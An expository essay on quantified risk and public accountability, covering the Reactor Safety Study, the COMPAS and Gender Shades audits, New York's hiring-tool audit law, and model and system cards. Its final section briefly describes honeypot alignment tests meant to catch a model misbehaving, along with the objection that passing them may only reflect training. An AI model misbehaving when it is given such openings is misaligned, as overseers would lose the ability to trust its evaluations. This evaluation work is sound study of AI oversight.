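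Simple multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. The chance that both fail is then:

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

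That is almost 11 times the first estimate, and nearly all of the risk comes from the mechanic. If the same mechanic also services a third generator, the chance of total failure stays at about one in 1,000, although a calculation that ignored the mechanic would put it at one in a million.

Shared causes are common in real accidents. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, including 628 that were important to safety. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out emergency power, and the cores of three reactors melted.

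Rasmussen's team knew about this problem and traced many of the connections between systems. Where it couldn't trace them, it sometimes used a shortcut. One calculation concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail one time in a trillion (10^-12). If one failure in 100 affected all of them, they would fail together one time in a million (10^-6). The team treated these as the lowest and highest plausible values and took the geometric mean:

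√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times higher. The team had no evidence about the rods that favoured one kind of average over the other.

### Reactors and meteorites

The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation, or about once in 200 years for a country with 100 reactors. This was much more often than many experts had assumed. But the team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year for all 100 reactors, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill 1,000 people in an American population centre. Graphs in the executive summary showed these two risks side by side, far below those from fires, plane crashes and earthquakes.

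The comparison was misleading in two ways. The rates for fires and plane crashes came from long records of actual events, while the rate for reactors came from a model of accidents that had never happened. The graphs also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. According to the team's own tables, an accident with a one in 10,000 chance per year would kill fewer than 10 people quickly but cause about 170 cancer deaths a year for decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years. The team said it left these deaths out because it had no comparable long-term figures for other disasters. The cancer figures appear elsewhere in the report, but anyone who looked only at the graphs would have missed them.

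Rasmussen's team wrote that a broader part of society should decide how much risk was acceptable. The commission was less careful in its press release, which called the study "soundly based and impressive" and emphasised that the risk was very low compared with other risks.

### The critics and the Lewis review

A draft of the Reactor Safety Study, released in August 1974, had already drawn about 90 letters of comment. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) records extensive comments on the calculations from the agency's own regulatory staff. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later published a book-length critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Congressman Morris Udall held hearings and told the regulator that many people thought the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for an independent group to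 write a new summary. The regulator instead appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review all of it.

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that event trees and fault trees were the best available way to estimate accident probabilities when there was enough data, but they were much more critical of the results. Rasmussen's team had said that its probabilities might be five times too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues called these error bounds "greatly understated", but they could not say how wide the bounds should be, or even whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had little data on many failures, and it had applied results from two reactors to 98 others. It had also given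 operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators did at Browns Ferry, which would tend to raise its estimate.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure used in the control rod calculation "boggles the mind". They also noted that this calculation had caused more controversy than any other statistical issue, although it was no more important than the rest. It was well defined mathematically, so critics could prove it wrong, whereas in arguments about vaguer judgements each side could only insist that the other was mistaken. The episode is good evidence that writing out a calculation exposes its errors, but it also shows that critics may spend their time on the errors that are easiest to prove.

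The error may not have mattered much. Lewis and colleagues used operating experience, including a German reactor whose shutdown system had turned out not to work, to derive a failure rate only four or five times higher than the study's.

The study was hard to check even after it was published. Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable" because readers could seldom follow a calculation from start to finish. The study's staff had ignored or evaded some good comments on the draft, and part of the regulator's staff had developed what the reviewers called a "siege mentality". Outsiders got a proper answer only after Congress pressed for one and a panel spent a year questioning everyone involved.

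In January 1979 the regulator accepted the Lewis report's findings. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff had to find out how far earlier licensing decisions had relied on the study and enclose the Lewis report with every future copy of it.

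The New York Times reported the agency's statement under the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", which was only partly right because the statement also supported wider use of risk assessment. People also disagreed about whether the study's figures were too reassuring. The electricity industry's research institute argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that they were probably too pessimistic.

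### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the retraction, pumps in a cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps didn't work either, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated it had closed. Cooling water escaped for hours while the operators misread the situation and turned off pumps the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, although little radiation reached the public.

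Most safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which empty a reactor quickly. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error, and the containment building held, as the team had expected in such cases. But the team had not predicted the sequence of events at the plant, which had a different design from the two it studied. Nor had it foreseen that operators would turn off the pumps because they misread an instrument.

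So the regulator had a useful warning for more than three years. It had not ignored everything in the study. Problems had already been dealt with at reactors with a faulty valve arrangement that the team had identified as a leading cause of meltdowns. But in September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the regulator's research nor its rules adequately reflected the study's findings on small leaks and human error.

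The low total was probably one reason. The agency's leaders had wanted to know whether reactors were safe, and a comparison with meteorites seemed to show that they were. Rasmussen's team encouraged this reading. Near the end of the report, the team expected calls for immediate design changes to address the largest contributors to the risk. It replied that if the risks were as small as it had found, such changes "may not be necessary" and could even be self-defeating. Regulators could see from the breakdown of the risk where to look, but the low total gave them a reason not to. Nobody can know whether better training for small leaks would have prevented the accident.

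The accident also shows how hard it is to test a very low probability, since a single accident made the team's estimate look doubtful but could not refute it. Lewis and colleagues cite 659 years of operating experience with this type of reactor, in the United States and abroad. If cores melt once in 20,000 years of operation, the chance of at least one meltdown in those 659 years is about 3%. If meltdowns are five times as frequent, the upper end of the team's range, the chance is about 15%.

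### How risk assessment came back

The accident at Three Mile Island revived the study's reputation, because the part that critics had attacked least proved the most useful. The regulator paid for research on the subjects where Lewis and colleagues had thought the study weak, including fires, earthquakes and human error. In 1988 it issued a rule on what plants must do if they lose all alternating current, a danger that Rasmussen's team had identified 13 years earlier. A new study of five plants followed in 1990. In a 1995 policy statement, the regulator called for more use of risk assessment wherever the data and methods were good enough, and in a 1998 guide it explained how to use risk assessment in requests to change the terms of a plant's licence.

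The regulator kept its older rules and still required plants to have several independent layers of protection, whatever the calculated probabilities were. This was sensible, since an extra layer may help in an accident that nobody thought to include in the calculations.

Companies also learned to use risk estimates in disputes over regulation. In the early 1980s the nuclear industry ran its own research programme, which concluded that severe accidents were extremely unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had predicted. According to Bartel, the industry presented these conclusions to try to prevent new rules on severe accidents.

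Opponents of nuclear power won an independent review and a public retraction, which the railroads never got from the Army engineers. Some of the neglected dangers later received serious attention. This fits the view that numbers are easier to challenge when someone has to respond to the critics, since these critics had the backing of a congressional committee and included several physicists.

But they won only on the total and the summary. The regulator kept and extended the method, so anyone disputing a plant's safety increasingly needed an engineer who could read a fault tree. In a later report, the Union of Concerned Scientists repeated an old complaint, that plant risk assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than experience showed. Other objections never fitted into the calculation. As Lewis and colleagues pointed out, the choice to use nuclear power depended at least as much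 on issues such as radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and a better estimate of the chance of a meltdown would not have settled either.

Quantifying the risk didn't win public support either. Wellock notes that support for nuclear power fell throughout the 1970s. On balance, the dispute helped people who wanted safer reactors more than those who wanted no reactors. It also disappointed the officials who had hoped that a probability would end the argument.

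### Did AI companies abandon a nuclear standard?

Some critics of the AI industry now argue that AI companies should have followed the example of nuclear safety. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue this in the most detail, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and their main concern is military use of AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of acceptable risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only estimate a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it people have to bear. Khlaaf and Myers West say that American safety limits were largely set this way, even during the Cold War. In their view, AI companies now do both jobs, deciding what counts as an acceptable danger and then assessing their own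 products against that standard, while citing competition with China as a reason to hurry.

Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their definitions. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets an existing limit and is therefore acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind treats a safety case as a way to set the limit. They also object to developers' claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", a term nobody has defined or quantified. By contrast, engineers grade safety equipment on a four-level scale, and equipment at the strictest level may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed.

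The best answer to them is that the nuclear history was less orderly than they suggest. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff first wrote down a numerical goal for major accidents, one in a million. Wellock describes this as an informal staff target that nobody could have verified without generations of operating experience. Starr wanted to measure acceptable risk partly to win over a public that he accused of "irrational anxiety". Regulators also relaxed standards when new reactors could not meet them. A 1965 draft of the design rules required the containment building to survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling. Engineers then realised that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment, and the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

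Voters had not agreed on a clear nuclear standard in those years, so AI companies can't have abandoned one. Copying the later numerical limits would also be difficult, because Lewis and colleagues advised against calculating absolute probabilities without adequate data, and there is even less data on AI catastrophes than there was on meltdowns. A company can at least test whether its model can help make a weapon, because it can observe the result.

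This answer works less well for AI built for a specific military task. The US Department of Defense already has a standard that defines acceptable risk for its systems, and a tool that helps choose targets has a specific use that engineers can test. If officials accepted a good score on general puzzles instead, they would be lowering an existing requirement, as Khlaaf and Myers West fear. The nuclear history also does not refute their complaint about who sets the limits. Rasmussen's team made many questionable calculations, but it did not claim the right to decide how much risk the public should accept.

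## What published audits of algorithms changed

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had a published calculation to challenge. People who distrust a commercial algorithm often have to make the first measurement themselves, because the company selling it has said little about how well it works for different groups. Researchers call this an audit. Journalists audited a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and academics audited software that labels faces as male or female. New York City required employers to obtain audits of their hiring software and publish the results.

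### A score for predicting reoffending

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

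The news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in 2016 without access to the formula. Florida's strong open-records laws let the reporters request the scores of all 18,610 people whom one county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they matched the pretrial scores to court and jail records. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used a two-year period in its own guide, which made that choice hard for the company to dispute.

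ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and got these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score had marked as risky, was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had received a low score, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the mistakes hurt black defendants and favoured white ones.

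Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, because a judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend. Positive predictive value measures this as the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffend. It was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so such a score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica preferred a third test, calibration, which requires that defendants with the same score, from 1 to 10, be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. COMPAS roughly passed that test too.

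### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Four quantities are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.

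The last term in the formula, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The middle term is the number of false alarms for each reoffender flagged. If the positive predictive value is 60%, there are 40 false alarms for every 60 reoffenders flagged. The first term is the number of reoffenders for each person who doesn't reoffend. In a group with a higher base rate, the score flags more reoffenders and so produces more false alarms, which fall on fewer people who would not have reoffended.

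Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in two groups of 3,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 1,500 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 975 of them and wrongly flags 650 of the other 1,500 people, a false positive rate of about 43%. In the second group the base rate is 40%, so 1,200 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 780 of them and wrongly flags 520 of the other 1,800, a false positive rate of about 29%. The score meets Northpointe's standard because its predictive value is the same in both groups, but it looks biased by ProPublica's standard because the false positive rates differ.

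A designer could instead set both error rates to 35% in each group. Then 65% of the people marked as risky in the first group would reoffend, but only 55% in the second, and Northpointe's complaint would be justified. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never wrongly marks anyone as risky. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates even with a higher bar for "risky" than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low.

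In Desrosières's terms, the two sides disagreed about the convention, not the measurement. More data could not have settled which kind of mistake matters more. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, but she also shows how the error rates affect defendants when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a court held everyone with a medium or high score for 100 extra days, black defendants who were not going to reoffend would be held 45 extra days on average, compared with 23 for white defendants who were not going to reoffend.

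ProPublica and Northpointe also both counted arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime, but this convention deserved more argument. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and Chouldechova's formula uses those base rates without correcting for this. A score could pass any of the three tests and still repeat that bias.

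### What the COMPAS dispute changed

ProPublica released its data, so other people could challenge its work as well as Northpointe's. Chouldechova used the data for her own analysis. Three years after the original article, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in the files ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years. The data was also used in much of the research on what makes an algorithm fair, which was a young subject in 2016.

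Northpointe was much less open. It disputed the analysis and gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, but kept the specific calculations secret. Outsiders could therefore measure the gap in error rates but couldn't find out which questions caused it. ProPublica also calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, prior crimes and later reoffending. That result is less certain than the simple counts because it depends on guessing correctly how the formula treats age and criminal history.

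The legal effect was small. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*, the appeal of a man who objected that he could not examine the formula behind the COMPAS score used at his sentencing. The court let judges keep considering the scores as long as a score did not decide the sentence. It also required written warnings on reports containing the scores, including one that some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads that warning knows there is a problem but not how much to adjust for it. The dispute did not oblige Northpointe to publish its formula or Broward County to stop using it.

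### Faces that software got wrong

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit called Gender Shades in 2018. They collected photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. All three products did well on men with lighter skin and badly on women with darker skin. Gebru later helped write the proposal for model cards, which grew out of the same concerns.

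Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, put the same photographs through the companies' software again in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. These were the error rates for women with darker skin:

| Company | Named in the original audit | Original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
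| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies named in the audit had released new versions within seven months of it. No law required them to respond. Ananny and Crawford warn that disclosure doesn't work on organisations that can tolerate exposure, but these companies' customers could easily compare products, and a headline about a one-in-three error rate was bad for business.

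The improvement had apparently not spread to the companies left out of the original audit. Amazon's error rate for women with darker skin was about the same as IBM's before the audit, and about 20 times Microsoft's new rate. This is fairly good evidence that being named made a difference, though it comes from only five companies. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs earlier, so they may have been improving too. The named companies may also have been working on updates before they saw the results.

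It is harder to tell whether the named companies' products got better at anything else. The second test repeated the first test's task on the same photographs, which were official portraits and much clearer than pictures from a security camera. Training software on more faces like these would have produced a real improvement, but perhaps a narrow one. The task was also to label faces as male or female, while many critics worry most about software that works out whose face it is. A lower error rate doesn't help someone who thinks the police should not scan crowds at all, and it might even make matters worse for them if better software sells more widely.

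### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

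The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who were chosen, and divides it by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

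Auditors must report the ratio by sex, by race and for each combination of the two. The ratio is unstable for small groups. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they still report the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it gives the smallest minorities the least protection.

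Many tools score every candidate instead of selecting some of them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. This can be misleading. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, who are 16 men and 4 women. The ratio for interviews is 4% divided by 16%, or 0.25, and the audit doesn't have to include it.

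Missing data can matter just as much. The city's example with the Native American women has another 250 applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded, and the auditor leaves them out. With them left out, the ratio for black applicants is 0.84. If all 250 were black and the tool rejected every one, it would be 0.51. Real cases are unlikely to be that extreme, but when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools could often be breaking the four-fifths rule.

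According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on an audit's results, even poor ones. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, though the tool may violate other laws against discrimination.

### What the audits count as an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues compared proposals for assessing algorithms with older kinds of impact assessment, including the environmental statements that the Bureau of Reclamation had to write. They argue that people construct an "impact" when they design an assessment, by deciding which harms to include, how to describe them and who will answer for them. The danger is that companies will settle on measures that are convenient to produce but far from what happens to the people affected.

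New York's impact ratio covers sex and race, which large employers already have to report to the federal government. It leaves out disability, age and pregnancy, though discrimination on these grounds is a familiar problem in hiring. According to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying helped shape both the choice of categories and the law's definition of the tools it covers.

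The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool chooses staff well. Software that picked names at random from a large pool would score close to 1.0 for every group, and the audit would show a qualified applicant it rejected no sign that anything was wrong. A critic can quickly recalculate the ratio, but that won't help an applicant who objects that the software judged her by her tone of voice.

Auditors have a lot of freedom even within this definition. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out certain periods of past data if they disclose the choice. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

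### Employers who decided that the law did not apply

The biggest obstacle for critics was finding an audit at all. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and the notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each site. The researchers then checked the results and asked employers for corrections. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

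This doesn't prove that the others were breaking the law. An employer whose audit the students didn't find might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have put the audit where the students couldn't find it, or be hiding a bad result. It might also have decided that the law didn't cover its software, which the city's rules made easy. They cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

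An employer that gives a tool's score half the weight and an interview the other half can therefore say that the score does not outweigh any other factor, and skip the audit. If it gives the score 51%, the law applies. Two companies could use the same software on the same applicants and have different duties, and applicants could not tell which company the law covered because the weights are private. The law has no formal procedure for disputing an employer's decision that the law doesn't cover it.

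Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer took down an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8 and did not respond when the researchers asked about it.

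Employers had a financial reason not to publish their ratios. The fine for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on a company's website could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. This is a version of Campbell's problem, but employers didn't have to falsify anything, because the law let them decide whether to publish the ratio.

The law had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools reduces algorithmic bias by definition, but the company's human recruiters may be more or less biased than the tools, and nobody has to audit them.

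The number of published audits grew slowly. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced list included audits from 25 companies. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 separate audits, including some published by software vendors. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although almost all of those companies use software to manage job applications. Some employers also replaced each old audit with the new one, so a critic who had not saved a copy could not check whether a tool had improved.

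### An audit of the city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told a city council committee that the department had not received many. She also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work.

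The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" (findings summarised in the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

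The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Because the audits were published, the staff could check the department's work and show that it had missed things. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Companies that had privately decided they were exempt were not on the lists, so nobody examined them.

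The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their software. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations, though it was unlikely to find such evidence while relying on complaints.

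Enforcement may become tougher. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Despite these steps, employers can still decide for themselves whether the law on hiring tools covers them. Wright and colleagues would change that by applying the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also have employers submit audits in a standard format to a common public collection.

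### The three cases by the steps of a challenge

The three cases broke down at different steps:

| Step | COMPAS | Gender Shades | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the claim | Yes, through a records request | Yes, by running the software | Only if the employer posted an audit |
| See the basis | Scores and later arrests, but not the formula | Test results, but not how companies built the software | Summary figures, but not applicants' records |
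| Rework it | Yes, and many researchers did | Yes, and a second test followed | The ratios, but not the choice of data |
| Get a reply | Voluntary and partial | Voluntary | No duty to answer critics |
| Affect the decision | Warnings in Wisconsin | New versions from all three named companies | At least one employer stopped using the tools in the city |

Gender Shades brought the quickest change, even though nobody could oblige the companies to reply. This is a problem for the view that publication achieves little without such a duty. Its defenders could count the companies' fear of bad publicity as pressure, but only in hindsight. It seems more important that the companies had no reason to defend the errors, since they could label more faces correctly without giving anything up. Northpointe, by contrast, could not have equalised the false positive rates without making a high score imply a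 different chance of reoffending for black and white defendants, or changing some other error rate.

Of the three cases, only Local Law 144 legally required companies to publish, and it left outsiders with the least to examine. Employers first decided privately whether the law covered them. Nobody could see or appeal that decision, and the employers with the worst results had the most reason to decide they were exempt. A law that requires companies to publish numbers can therefore help critics less than an ordinary records law like Florida's, which let reporters request the scores without first persuading anyone that COMPAS was covered.

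The people who reworked the figures noticed things that the figures left out, as the conditional view predicts. Chouldechova discussed biased arrest data, and Gerchick and colleagues looked for the applicants with no recorded race or sex. Wright and colleagues noticed that a job seeker who reads a poor impact ratio still can't tell whether human recruiters would treat her better. They would require employers to publish figures for the alternative hiring process too.

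## What outsiders can check in model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell and colleagues (2019), including Gebru and Raji, proposed that developers publish error rates like those in the face audits instead of waiting for an outsider to measure them. Each model would come with a document of a page or two. Its nine sections would cover the model's details, intended use, factors likely to affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

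Developers were expected to break down the results by group and by combinations of groups, because an overall figure can hide a serious failure. In the invented hiring example, it hid the failure for disabled applicants.

Mitchell and colleagues also asked developers to explain their choice of metrics and groups. In Desrosières's terms, a critic could then question the convention as well as the measurement. If cards became standard, buyers could compare models, and regulators would have a better idea of what to ask. But developers still decided what to test and did the testing, and publishing a card was voluntary.

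### Which parts developers fill in

Many developers published model cards, especially on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 of them. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often left blank the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, the last two of which critics need most.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had sparse ones or none, and found that this moderately increased downloads. Developers therefore have some reason to write a card. The experiment doesn't show whether they have reason to be frank in it, since a long list of limitations could put users off.

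*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found better documentation in a much smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses for the model. About 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can explain the model's outputs. The two studies used different samples and categories, so we can't tell from them whether practice improved in between.

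The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest developers each year. A company gets one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100, such as the energy it used in training or how it tested for risks. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it then fell to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

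Part of the fall in average scores may come from changes to the index, because the researchers introduced new indicators in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time. Keeping the old indicators would have made the averages easier to compare but the method more rigid. The index also puts different kinds of disclosure on a single scale, so a company gets the same point for disclosing its energy use as for disclosing how it tested for biological risk. A reader who objects to this equal weighting can at least look up the individual points and count only the ones they consider important.

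The researchers found that companies tend to publish the results of their capability and risk tests. The companies did less well at disclosing their methods, involving third parties, making tests reproducible, and reporting whether test questions had appeared in the training data. As a result, outsiders often can't reproduce the published results.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Law schools had much more to gain from a higher rank because it brought them stronger applicants.

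### Three system cards from autumn 2026

The system cards for leading models are much longer than the page or two that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, runs to more than 90 pages. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a card for a new model at the start of September. All three documents are long, but an outsider who tries to repeat their tests will soon have difficulty.

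One obstacle is getting the right version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A researcher with an ordinary account can test how well those safeguards hold, but can't properly measure the model's underlying ability in those areas without Anthropic's permission.

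Some outsiders get access to test the models. Google's report has sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic's card for its next version, released in November, has a section on METR's findings about the model's capabilities. Other outsiders have to rely on what these testers report.

OpenAI's safety results for GPT-6 Astra are hard for outsiders to check, partly because of the test material. In its summary of the model's card, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely to difficult requests than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these requests came from real use of OpenAI's products, and others from people trying to provoke bad answers. Real requests make the test more realistic, but OpenAI can hardly publish its customers' conversations so that critics can rerun the test.

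The summary also reports many of its results as comparisons with the older model. Unsafe answers fall by half whether the rate drops from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, but most people would feel very differently about using the two models. A reader comparing OpenAI's model with Google's needs the actual rates for both, measured on the same requests.

To reproduce a result, an outsider needs to know the test conditions as well as the model and questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how easily these can be misreported. Two days after releasing it in June, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had labelled Fable's results as Mythos's. It also corrected the setting at which Fable did best on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, from "max effort" to "high effort". The mistakes were small, but anyone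 trying to reproduce the Vending-Bench result from the first version would have used the wrong setting. Anthropic listed the changes at the front of the card, where readers of the first version could find them.

OpenAI made a more important change to its account of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Some are honeypots, situations that give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. They are open to Cotra's objection that a good result may only reflect training on similar cases. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to training and to the Hugging Face break-in. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

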